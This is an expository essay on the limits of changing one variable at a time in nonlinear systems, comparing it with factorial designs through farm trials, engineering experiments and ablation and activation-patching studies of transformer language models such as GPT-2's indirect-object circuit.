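# Changing one variable at a time in nonlinear systems, and what it can miss inside neural networks

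## What changing one variable can and cannot show

A standard way to test for causes is to change one variable, leave the others as they were, and check whether the outcome changes. Agronomists do this when they vary the fertiliser on otherwise identical plots, and geneticists do it when they disable one gene in a mouse. More recently, researchers studying artificial neural networks have used the same method, switching off one internal part of a network and measuring how the network's answers change.

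The results of changing one variable at a time are easy to interpret when the effects of separate causes add up. In many systems they don't. Either of two causes may be enough on its own, or both may be needed, so the result of changing one depends on the state of the other. Even a careful experimenter can then dismiss a real cause, or credit one cause with an effect that two produced together. Statisticians, philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about how serious this problem is, and researchers who study language models now disagree about it too.

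### Interventions, settings and interactions

A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent the storm. Reading the needle is an observation, while moving it is an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond as it normally would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a survey of theories that treat causes as ways to change their effects, describes the ideal intervention as "surgical", meaning that any change in the outcome comes only through the variable the experimenter altered. A drug trial without a placebo doesn't meet this condition, because being given a pill may help patients even if the drug does nothing.

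The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a system as a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable's value from its direct causes. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations alone. Variables that depend on it may still change, because their own equations still apply. Changing one variable therefore does not hold all the others fixed, which matters a good deal in neural networks, where one altered part feeds into hundreds of others.

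When an experimenter changes one variable, the values of the other variables are the *setting* of the test. A response is *additive* if it is the sum of a separate contribution from each variable, so that each variable has the same effect in every setting. Suppose a tomato plant yields 2 kg untreated, 5 kg with fertiliser, 4 kg with extra water and 7 kg with both. Fertiliser adds 3 kg with or without the extra water, so a grower can learn its full effect on yield by testing it in either condition.

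Now suppose the plant with both treatments yields 10 kg. Fertiliser still adds 3 kg to a dry plant, but it adds 6 kg to a watered one. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of changing two or more variables together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here the treatments together add 8 kg and their separate effects sum to 5 kg, so the interaction is 3 kg.

For two variables that are each either off (0) or on (1), write y11 for the outcome with both on, y10 with only the first on, y01 with only the second on, and y00 with neither. The interaction is then the cross-difference

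y11 − y10 − y01 + y00.

The same number equals (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00), which is the first variable's effect with the second on minus its effect with the second off. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, use this expression to define additive interaction between two treatments, with the share of patients who respond as the outcome.

Whether two causes interact also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose an infection strikes 40 per cent of untreated people, 20 per cent of those on either of two drugs, and 10 per cent of those on both. Each drug halves the risk with or without the other, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. In percentage points, each drug lowers the risk by 20 when taken alone but by only 10 when added to the other. The cross-difference is therefore 10, and the drugs do interact on that scale. Walter and Belo note that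 the absence of interaction on one scale implies interaction on another. Anyone claiming that two causes do or don't interact therefore has to say how they measured the outcome.

### Three ways to join two causes

The easiest cases to follow are the extreme ones, where the outcome is also on or off and depends on the two causes through one of three rules. Under OR, the outcome occurs if at least one cause is on, as when either of two pumps can keep a tank full. Under AND, it occurs only if both are on, as with a safe that needs two keys. Under exclusive-or, it occurs if exactly one is on, as with a staircase lamp that has a switch on each floor.

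| Rule | y00 | y10 | y01 | y11 | Switching one cause off, from both on | Switching one cause on, from both off | Cross-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 |

The OR rule is a pure case of *redundancy* because either cause is enough, so removing only one changes nothing. An engineer who stops one pump, restarts it, and then stops the other sees the tank stay full both times and might conclude that neither pump contributes. If the engineer started with an empty tank and both pumps off, turning on either pump alone would fill it.

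Under the AND rule, by contrast, removing either cause removes the whole effect, which is called *joint necessity*. Someone who removes one key at a time finds that each key accounts for all of the opening. If these results were treated as shares of the credit, they would add up to 200 per cent, whereas under OR they would add up to zero. Someone who starts with no keys and tries each alone finds that neither has any effect.

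The causes a test can detect depend on the state the system starts in. Removing one part at a time from a working system reveals the parts of an AND but hides those of an OR, while adding one part at a time to a system at rest does the opposite.

With exclusive-or, flipping either switch always changes the lamp, so changing one switch always shows an effect. The direction of that effect depends on the other switch. Turning the upstairs switch on lights the lamp if the downstairs switch is off, and puts it out if the downstairs switch is on. The average effect of the upstairs switch over these two settings is zero, which is very misleading because the switch changes the lamp in both.

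### Nonlinearity alone is not the problem

A response can be nonlinear without the effect of one variable depending on the values of the others. The response x1² + x2² is nonlinear, since raising x1 from 1 to 2 adds 3 and raising it from 2 to 3 adds 5. Yet raising x1 from 1 to 3 adds 8 whether x2 is 0 or 100. Because the response is additive, an experimenter who varies x1 over its range at a single value of x2 obtains a curve that holds, up to a constant, at every other value of x2. People often attribute the dependence of effects on background values to nonlinearity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy too ties it to "the non-linear case", but that is slightly too broad.

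Now suppose the sum passes through a threshold, so that the outcome is 1 if x1² + x2² is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. As before, x1 moves from 1 to 3. If x2 is 0, the sum goes from 1 to 9 and the outcome stays at 0. If x2 is 1, the sum goes from 2 to 10 and the outcome changes from 0 to 1. If x2 is 4, the sum goes from 17 to 25 and the outcome stays at 1. Comparing x2 at 0 with x2 at 1 gives the AND row of the table, and comparing x2 at 1 with x2 at 4 gives the OR row. The equation is the same throughout, so whether two causes count as redundant or as jointly necessary can depend on the range of values an experimenter tries.

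Two variables can interact even when the output has no curve or threshold in either one. The product x1 × x2 is a straight line in either variable when the other is fixed, but the slope of that line is the value of the fixed variable. Changing one variable at a time can miss interactions when an operation combines the variables' contributions in some way other than adding them.

### Four ways to go wrong

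Several distinct mistakes tend to go under the one heading of "interactions", and only some of them deserve it.

The most familiar mistake is to conclude from a null result that a variable is not a cause, when redundancy has hidden its effect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this mistake to the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory, which research on neural networks tends to take for granted. In the theory's simplest version, one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. If two causes are each sufficient for an outcome, removing either one alone does not prevent it, so this test misses both. Mueller notes that Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary. A clean positive result from removing a variable is therefore stronger evidence that it is a cause than a null result is that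 it is not.

A second mistake is to apply a result from one setting to another where the effect is reversed. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, which found that drinking alcohol promoted infection in younger people and protected older people against it. A study of students alone could have measured the effect on students correctly and still have led to harmful advice for older people.

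Extrapolating from a small change to a large one is a separate error, and it can occur with only one variable. Near x1 = 1, the response x1² rises by about 2 for each unit of x1. Extending that rate to x1 = 10 predicts a rise of 18, but the true rise is 99. Thresholds are worse, because a small change in the input that stays below the threshold has no effect on the output and doesn't show what a larger change would do.

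Finally, the system may reorganise when someone disturbs it. Suppose the second pump stays idle until the first one fails. Stopping the first pump leaves the tank full, as in the OR case, but here the second pump was contributing nothing before the test. The intervention may still be perfectly surgical, since the second pump starts because the first one stops. The measured effect then correctly describes what happens to the tank when the first pump stops, but it is a bad estimate of how much water that pump was delivering. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to look at the second pump as well as the tank.

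### Intervening inside a language model

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. These scores are called *logits*, and a fixed formula converts them into probabilities. Nearly all the language model experiments discussed here concern one design, the transformer.

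*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how much of the transformer's design is addition. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which begins as an encoding of the token. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. There are two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information within a single stream. Each attention layer consists of several *attention heads* that operate in parallel, and their outputs are also added together.

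So far this resembles x1² + x2², because each head may compute something complicated but its output is added to a sum. Interactions arise when later nonlinear steps take that sum as input. Before each layer, layer normalisation rescales the stream by its overall size, so the effect of one head's output depends on what all the others have written. MLP layers apply a curved function to mixtures of the stream's entries. Attention heads compute weights over the earlier tokens that must sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the rest. Elhage and colleagues could keep their additive description simple partly because they worked with small models that had no MLP layers and set layer normalisation aside.

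A *component* is any internal part of a network that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with an average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. Zero is the crudest choice because it has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may depend on a component's usual output. Mueller remarks that researchers generally do not consider zero ablation principled unless zero is the component's normal resting value.

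An experiment meant to remove one component can instead remove parts of several. In ordinary transformer code, a layer's heads pass through a shared output matrix before their result reaches the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a program, found during an audit of an existing implementation, that blanked out a head-sized slice of the layer's output after that matrix had mixed the heads. This removed an arbitrary blend of every head's contribution to some of the output channels. Such an experiment fails whether or not the heads interact, because it doesn't change just one variable.

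*Activation patching*, a more selective intervention, replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another and measures the change in the model's answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and that for "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Since both prompts are English sentences about a location, patching a component that handles only those shared features has little effect on the answer. Patching from an Italian version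 of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components that represent the language.

The *clean* input produces the behaviour under study, and the *corrupted* input is an altered version that does not. Researchers can patch in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* puts a clean value into a corrupted run to see what restores it. These correspond to the two starting points in the table above. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising one component at a time finds two components joined by AND but misses two joined by OR, and that denoising does the reverse.

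When one component feeds into another, a researcher who uses only denoising can find the later component and miss the earlier one. In a toy example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. But denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean output already includes what the head supplied.

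The choice of outcome measure matters here for the reason Walter and Belo gave for clinical trials. Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are roughly additive in logits. They are not additive in probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Counting right and wrong answers distorts the effects further, since it applies a threshold to the final output. A component that contributes substantially to the answer can then show no effect, while the whole effect is attributed to another that adds only the last small amount needed to cross the threshold.

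### The indirect object task

One small example recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called *indirect object identification*. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and give the other.

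The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It is positive if Mary's logit is higher than John's, and anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. The average score was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the same model on a different set of prompts, so the 99.3 per cent figure depends partly on the sentences used and on how one counts a success.

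GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour, and Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some of the heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for "subject"), use that information to steer later attention away from John. Three *name-mover heads* at the end of the chain, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10 (counting from zero), put most of their attention on the correct name and copy it to the output. Two more heads make the correct answer less likely, and eight backup heads take over if the regular name movers are removed. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent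 of the original score.

Their experiments include a case where additivity very nearly holds. The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals about John: which name it is and where it first appears in the sentence. By patching in outputs from altered sentences, Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately and then both together. The score was 3.55 with neither reversed, 1.77 with the name signal reversed, −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and −3.16 with both reversed. The cross-difference is 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16, or about −0.4. That is small compared with the effect of reversing the position signal, which lowers the score by 4.5 when the name signal is intact and by 4.9 when it is reversed. Varying the two signals one at a time would therefore have given a fair picture of both.

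Removing one component at a time is less informative for the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single MLP layer after the first made little difference to the score, but removing all eleven together lowered it to −1.1, meaning the model now preferred John. If the effects simply added, each layer would have to account for about 0.4 of that fall on average. The model's good performance after each single removal suggests redundancy instead, although the experiment did not establish which layers compensate for which. A researcher who had stopped at the single removals might well have concluded that the later MLP layers hardly matter to the task.

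Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to the same circuit in 2026, calling it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model. They used noising on 1,000 pairs of sentences, patching in values from a partner sentence with three unrelated names. Patching the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the score by about 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so disabling more of the model did less harm. This happened because the effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, patching them lowers the score by 1.44, so they normally help. When the circuit is already patched, patching them too raises the score by 1.08, so in that setting they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Both measurements are correct for their own settings. The gap between them, about 2.5, is the cross-difference, which Vaidyanathan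 and colleagues show is also present in ordinary patching scores.

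## The case for changing one variable at a time

Defenders of single-variable experiments can accept that the heads outside GPT-2 small's circuit help in one setting and hurt in another. Such an interaction limits where a result applies, but the result still holds in the setting that produced it.

### Mill's method of difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the method in 1843 and named it the *method of difference*. An investigator compares a case where something occurs with one where it does not. The two cases must have "every circumstance in common save one", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction*. The circumstance that differs is then the effect, the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. In *The Four Experimental Methods*, Mill describes how experimenters can use the method. They start with a case where A, B and C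 precede an outcome, leave out A, and see whether the outcome still follows.

Whatever the two cases share cannot explain why they differ. If B and C were present both times, they alone cannot explain why the outcome occurred only once. The investigator therefore doesn't need a complete list of the other causes or a theory of how they work.

It is hard to find two cases that differ in only one way. Mill's example was Iceland spar, a crystal that splits light into two rays. To learn by this method which of its properties is responsible, one would need a second substance identical to it in every property but one, and nobody has one. Plots of land don't match exactly either, which is why agronomists use many plots and assign treatments at random. Neural networks come much closer to providing matching cases. A researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice and get the same internal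 values, then repeat the run with a single attention head's output altered. Any change in the answer comes from that alteration, including its effects on later layers.

The method supports only a modest claim. Each key of the two-key safe is "an indispensable part of the cause". Taking one away shows that the safe would not have opened without it, but doesn't show how much the other key contributed. In the notation used earlier, the test measures y11 − y01. That difference is exact whether or not the variables interact, and additivity matters only when someone applies the difference to another setting.

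Experimenters often need to know only what one variable does while the others stay fixed. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, describes the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1935 argument that experimenters want "simple effects", the effect of each treatment separately. Suppose fertiliser adds 3 kg to the yield of a dry tomato plant and 6 kg to that of a watered one. A grower with no irrigation needs the 3 kg figure, and the average of 4.5 kg is wrong for both plants. The review also quotes a warning from two later statisticians, Brittain and Wittes, that a trial testing two interacting treatments together gives a biased estimate of what one of them does alone.

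### Learning from each run

By the middle of the twentieth century, most statisticians preferred factorial designs, which vary several variables within one planned set of runs. They had largely accepted Ronald Fisher's objection that one-at-a-time plans waste observations and cannot reveal interactions. The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage dissented in 1947. In his 2007 MIT lecture *Design of Experiments*, Daniel Frey quotes their complaint that a factorial design places observations in regions "that may be of no interest". Friedman and Savage argued that an experimenter looking for the combination of values that gives the highest output should choose each run based on the earlier ones.

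*A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods*, an early test on problems with two variables, partly supports changing one variable at a time. Methods that adjusted as they went did better than methods that fixed every run in advance, so changing one variable at a time beat the factorial plan. Steepest ascent, which moves both variables together in the direction of fastest improvement, did better still. The benefit seems to have come from adapting to results, which doesn't require changing variables one at a time.

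Adapting an experiment as it runs is practical only when results arrive quickly. A field trial takes a season, so it makes sense to plan all of it at the start. The statistician Cuthbert Daniel noted in *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research* that results come much faster in the process industries than in agriculture. In 1973 he defended scientists who change one variable at a time because they hope to learn something from every run. He said the effects must be at least three or four times the average random error of a trial, a condition Frey's lecture also quotes.

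A one-at-a-time effect is the difference between two single measurements, so its error is about 1.4 times the error of one measurement. If errors follow a bell curve and the true effect is only as large as the error of one measurement, the experimenter gets the effect's direction wrong about one time in four. When the true effect is four times as large as that error, the direction is wrong only about twice in a thousand experiments.

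*Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation* (Foster, 2009) describes five kinds of plan that Daniel distinguished. In the *standard* plan, the experimenter changes one variable, restores it, and moves on to the next. In the *strict* plan, the experimenter leaves each change in place when making the next. The *paired* plan uses two set-ups, one with every variable low and the other with every variable high, and switches the same variable in both. With the two water pumps, switching one pump would give different results in the two set-ups, which would expose the redundancy with only twice as many runs as a standard plan. A researcher who runs both noising and denoising on every component is doing much the same thing.

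### Adaptive one-at-a-time experiments

Frey and others later quantified when these plans work. In an *adaptive* one-at-a-time experiment, the engineer measures a baseline, changes one variable, keeps the change if the result is the best so far, and otherwise reverses it. The engineer repeats this once for each remaining variable. Seven variables with two values each take eight runs.

The other plan in the comparison was the *orthogonal array*, a small selection of the possible combinations in which every variable takes each of its values equally often. With seven two-valued variables, it also takes eight runs. But it estimates each variable's effect more precisely, because the estimate is a difference between two averages of four runs and has a quarter of the variance of the one-at-a-time estimate.

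In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (2003), Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer asked instead which plan leads to the better product. They collected 27 published engineering experiments that had tried every combination of their variables and had measured 66 outcomes in total. They simulated both plans on each outcome, with equal numbers of runs and varying amounts of added noise. The table gives the average improvement as a percentage of the gap between the average combination and the best one.

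| Share of variation due to interactions | Outcomes | One at a time, no noise | Array, no noise | One at a time, noise as large as the effects | Array, noise as large as the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 19 | 100 | 99 | 69 | 75 |
| 10–25% | 16 | 96 | 90 | 64 | 70 |
| 25–50% | 10 | 86 | 67 | 56 | 50 |
| Over 50% | 21 | 80 | 39 | 59 | 35 |

Noise hurts the one-at-a-time plan more than the array, as Daniel's rule implies. Surprisingly, the lower rows show that strong interactions hurt the array far more. Frey and colleagues concluded that the adaptive one-at-a-time plan tends to do better when noise is below about a quarter of the effects, or when interactions account for more than a quarter of them.

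One of their cases, a process that sprays a ceramic coating onto metal to leave as few pores as possible, shows how this can happen. Averaged over all settings of the other three variables, porosity was 6.3 per cent at four detonations a second and 4.7 per cent at two, so using the array always led to choosing two. But with the other variables at their best values, porosity was 1.0 per cent at four and 2.1 per cent at two, so the array never led to the best combination. The adaptive plan sometimes did, depending on the order in which the engineer changed the variables, because it tested the detonation rate after the engineer had already improved other settings. Frey's later lecture attributes most of the adaptive plan's advantage to such accidental use of interactions between pairs of variables.

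The adaptive plan also suits how people run experiments in practice, because it still leaves a usable result if someone stops it early. Frey describes a farm equipment company that abandoned more than half of its planned experiments, in one case because the third had already produced an acceptable design.

These results are narrow. None of the 27 experiments had more than six variables, and the plan was good at finding improvements but did not explain them. An engineer who reaches 1.0 per cent porosity this way has not learned which variables interact, which is what a researcher trying to explain a network wants to know.

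### The principle that few effects matter

Mill expected most single-variable results to carry over to other settings. He thought that causes acting together generally produce the sum of their separate effects, and he called other cases "special and exceptional". Statisticians have a more careful version of this expectation, which uses the idea of a variable's *main effect*, its effect averaged over the values of the other variables. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) traces two working principles to earlier statisticians. *Effect hierarchy*, from Frank Yates in 1937, is the principle that main effects and interactions between few variables tend to matter more than interactions among many. *Effect sparsity*, from George Box and Daniel Meyer in 1986, is the principle that only a small number of effects are important.

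Many modellers include an interaction between two variables in a model only if both have main effects, or, in a weaker version of the rule, if at least one does, according to *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025). One justification, which the paper credits to the statistician David Cox, is that large main effects are more likely to lead to appreciable interactions than small ones. If that is right, an experimenter can test variables one at a time, discard those that have little effect, and look for interactions among the rest.

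Frey's lecture includes an experiment on an electric model aeroplane that fits the principles well. It measured flight time and had seven variables, which gave 128 possible designs. The four largest terms in the fitted model were the main effects of gear ratio, number of motors, battery cells and motor type. The fifth was an interaction between wing area and number of motors. Wing area had no appreciable main effect, and an engineer who discarded it for that reason would have missed that a larger wing helps a plane with two motors. Only the weaker assumption allows this interaction.

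Main effects accounted for at least half of the variation in roughly two-thirds of the 66 engineering outcomes, and interactions accounted for more than half in the other 21. Frey and colleagues caution that they may have overstated the interactions, since they counted all variation that main effects did not explain as interaction, including any measurement error. Even so, the figures support little more than the claim that main effects usually dominate. A single-variable test also measures an effect at one setting of the other variables, while the principles concern averages over many settings, and the two agree only when interactions are small.

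### Why researchers sweep components singly

Interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of networks do, commonly begin with a *sweep*, in which they ablate or patch one component, record the effect, restore the component, and move on to the next. The most obvious reason is that a sweep takes far less compute than testing combinations. A sweep of GPT-2 small's attention heads takes 144 altered runs for each pair of prompts. Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296, and testing every subset would take more than 10^43. The model's MLP layers also have 36,864 neurons, which form nearly 680 million pairs. The number of runs in a sweep grows only in proportion to the number of components, and fast approximations can reduce it further.

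Noise is hardly a concern, because the same prompt normally gives the same result every time. Results vary between prompts, but researchers can easily average over thousands of them. Frey and colleagues advised treating noise as zero for deterministic computer simulations, and in their data the adaptive plan did best at every level of interaction when noise was zero. This only weakly supports sweeping a network, because a sweep restores each component before testing the next, while the adaptive plan keeps its improvements. Some automated programs for finding circuits are closer to the adaptive plan, since they delete one connection at a time and keep each deletion that barely changes the output.

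A sweep also requires no prior guess about which components matter. To test several heads together, a researcher has to choose the group first, and in an unfamiliar network there may be nothing to base the choice on. The researcher can use the individual scores from a sweep as a guide to where to look.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploratory and confirmatory patching. In *exploratory* patching, a researcher patches components one at a time, usually in a sweep, to form a hypothesis about the circuit. In *confirmatory* patching, the researcher patches many components at once to check whether the proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour. They advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, before moving to heads or neurons. They also recommend using prompts that differ in one narrow respect for exploration, and a wide range of prompts for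 confirmation. On this view, the sweep produces a shortlist of components, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for missing interactions if a joint test follows.

The joint test catches some of the sweep's mistakes. Suppose two redundant heads both score zero and the researcher leaves both out of the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit then removes both heads together, and the behaviour fails. But if the researcher includes one of them, the behaviour survives and the test doesn't reveal that the other is missing. Wang and colleagues' test of their 26-head circuit is therefore better evidence that those heads nearly suffice than that the other heads play no part.

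Researchers seem to have still relied on single-component experiments in 2026, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues analysed what ordinary patching scores contain and *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examined faulty code for ablating individual heads. The exploratory defence justifies using the scores to choose what to study next, but not publishing a ranking of heads by their single effects as a ranking of how much each contributes, because, as with the keys and the pumps, such scores don't measure each component's share of the result.

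### What the defence concedes

If a researcher changes only one component and the system's output changes, that component affects the output in that setting. This remains true whatever researchers later learn about the other components.

A null result is less secure because it depends on the further assumption that nothing else could have produced the outcome. Two chapters after presenting his methods in *A System of Logic*, Mill acknowledged that he had simplified by supposing that each effect had only one cause. Changing each component in both directions, as in Daniel's paired plan, removes only some of the risk. Suppose a model gives the right answer when, and only when, at least two of three heads are working. Removing any one head from the intact model changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one head when all three are disabled, even though the three together determine the answer.

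## The case for changing several variables together

A researcher could discover that those three heads matter by disabling any two of them at once. Statisticians have recommended such joint changes for a century, partly because they expose interactions. Joint changes also give more precise results for the same amount of work, even when the variables don't interact.

### Fisher's reply to his director

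In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, advised in the journal of the Ministry of Agriculture that in field trials "only one question should be asked at a time" (reported in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Ronald Fisher, whom Russell had brought to Rothamsted in 1919, disagreed in the journal's next volume. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), he compared an experiment to a questionnaire put to nature: "if we ask her a single question, she will often refuse to answer" until the experimenter raises some other topic. For example, if the effect of phosphate depends on how much nitrogen is in the soil, a question about phosphate alone has no single answer.

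Fisher granted that farmers care far more about the effects of single treatments than about comparisons involving several, but he argued that a large, complex experiment measures even those single effects more efficiently. Speed points out that Fisher could not yet name one experiment that anyone had successfully run on his principles. But Fisher's paper included the plan of a trial on winter oats, and he and a colleague published the results the following year.

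In *The Experimental Determination of the Value of Top Dressings with Cereals*, Eden and Fisher tested nitrogen fertiliser spread on a growing crop. They varied the timing (March or June), the amount (112 or 224 pounds an acre) and the chemical form (sulphate or muriate of ammonia), which made eight combinations. They divided the field into eight blocks of 12 plots. Each block had one plot for every combination and four plots with no added nitrogen, and they drew lots for the positions.

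Sixty-four plots therefore received nitrogen, 32 of them in March and 32 in June. The same 64 also split evenly by amount and by chemical form, so every plot contributed to all three comparisons. Testing the three variables one at a time with the same precision would take 128 plots, 32 for the starting combination and 32 for each of the three changes.

Plots with no added nitrogen yielded 44.1 hundredweight of straw an acre. When nitrogen was applied in March, one dose gave 51.3 and two gave 58.6, so the second dose raised the yield about as much as the first. When it was applied in June, one dose gave 49.3 and two gave 48.8. A trial that varied only the amount would have found the second dose useful or useless, depending on the month. The interaction, which is the difference in the second dose's effect between the two months, is 7.8 hundredweight. That is about two and a half times its standard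 error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The grain yields showed no clear interaction.

Eden and Fisher mention a further benefit, a "wider inductive basis". They measured the effect of each variable in four different settings, so a farmer has more reason to expect the effect to hold in a fifth.

### Three variables in eight runs

Frank Yates, who also worked at Rothamsted, described an imaginary quarrel to show how separate experiments can cast doubt on each other's results. One researcher spends three years testing fertilisers on what seems to be the best variety of a crop. Another then announces that a different variety is better, which puts the fertiliser results in doubt. The fertiliser researcher can reply that the variety trials are just as doubtful, because they used an amount of fertiliser that nobody will now recommend. If they had tested every variety with every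 amount of fertiliser, neither would have had reason to complain.

*Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) reports a trial of nitrogen, slag (a source of phosphate) and potash on peas. The trial had 24 plots, three for each of the eight combinations. The table shows the average yield per plot in pounds.

| Nitrogen | Slag | Potash | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 51.4 |
| yes | no | no | 63.8 |
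| no | yes | no | 54.3 |
| no | no | yes | 52.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 57.9 |
| yes | no | yes | 54.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 50.5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 54.4 |

The main effect of nitrogen is the average yield of the four rows with nitrogen (57.7) minus the average of the four without it (52.1), a gain of 5.6 pounds. Grouping the same eight rows by slag, then by potash, shows that slag lowered the yield by 1.2 pounds and potash by 4.0. The comparisons don't interfere with one another, because the rows with and without nitrogen contain slag equally often and potash equally often.

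Suppose an experiment runs each of the eight combinations of three two-level variables once. Each main effect is then the difference between the average of four runs and the average of the other four. A one-at-a-time plan of the same precision needs four runs at the starting combination and four for each of the three changes, or sixteen in total, and these provide no information about interactions. With k variables, the full factorial takes 2^k runs, and the equally precise one-at-a-time plan takes (k + 1) × 2^(k−1), which is (k + 1)/2 times as many. For seven variables, the full factorial takes 128 runs and the one-at-a-time plan takes 512.

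The pea trial also shows how an interaction could make separate experiments misleading. Averaged over slag, nitrogen added 8.0 pounds without potash but only 3.3 with it, an interaction of −4.7. Yates observed that someone who tested nitrogen only on plots that had all received potash would have thought its effect trivial, "a seriously erroneous judgment". That is true only if the interaction is real. It is about one and a half times its standard error, and Yates noted that it was not statistically significant. In the absence of better evidence, he recommended using the average effects.

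The statistician George Box recounts how engineers at the ball-bearing maker SKF planned four runs with a standard cage (the part that keeps the balls apart) and four with a cheaper one. Their adviser, Christer Hellstrand, showed them that they could also vary the heat treatment and the fit of the outer ring in the same eight runs, and still estimate the effect of the cage just as precisely. The cage made little difference. The relative life of the bearings was 18 with neither of the other changes, 21 with the heat treatment, 23 with the new ring and 106 with both, which is 80 more than adding the two separate gains would predict.

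Box thought that engineers had probably missed this for decades because they changed one variable at a time. That is plausible if they restored each variable before changing the next, since they would have found two small improvements. Under the adaptive plan that Frey and colleagues studied, they would have kept whichever change they made first, tried the other on top of it, and reached 106 in three runs.

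Fisher's argument about precision also has limits. The eight-run design measures an average over four settings precisely, but at any one setting it compares only one run with one other. The sixteen-run, one-at-a-time plan compares four runs with four at the starting combination, so it gives a more precise answer per comparison if the experimenter cares only about that combination, as Neyman's argument for simple effects implies. The statistician John Wishart warned of another problem in 1934, that more combinations need larger blocks, where the soil varies more. Yates worked through a case with three fertilisers at three levels each on 54 plots. Even if the error variance per plot were twice that of separate trials, the factorial design would still be 50 per cent more efficient, because each comparison would use three times as many plots.

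Neither kind of noise is much of a concern in a neural network, so interactions between variables are almost the only reason to change several at once.

### A ridge

The adaptive plan fails when both changes are harmful separately and helpful together. Suppose an engineer wants the highest value of

f(x, y) = −10(x − y)² − 0.1(x + y − 10)².

The first term heavily penalizes any difference between x and y, and the second lightly penalizes any sum other than 10. Together they form a long, narrow ridge along the line x = y, which rises gently to a peak of 0 at (5, 5).

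At (0, 0) the value is −10. Raising either x or y by 1 lowers it to −18.1, because the light penalty falls from 10 to 8.1 but the difference between the variables adds a penalty of 10. Lowering either variable by 1 gives −22.1. An engineer who tries all four steps will conclude that (0, 0) is the best point available. Raising both variables by 1 gives −6.4, and four more such steps reach the peak. The interaction is −6.4 + 18.1 + 18.1 − 10 = 19.8, more than twice the size of the effect of raising either variable alone.

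Smaller steps help, but slowly. Raising x by 0.1 improves the value slightly, to about −9.9. A small increase in y then helps, and the engineer can keep alternating between the two. If each move is the best possible change to one variable, it closes about 2 per cent of the remaining distance to the peak, so the engineer needs about 115 moves to get nine-tenths of the way.

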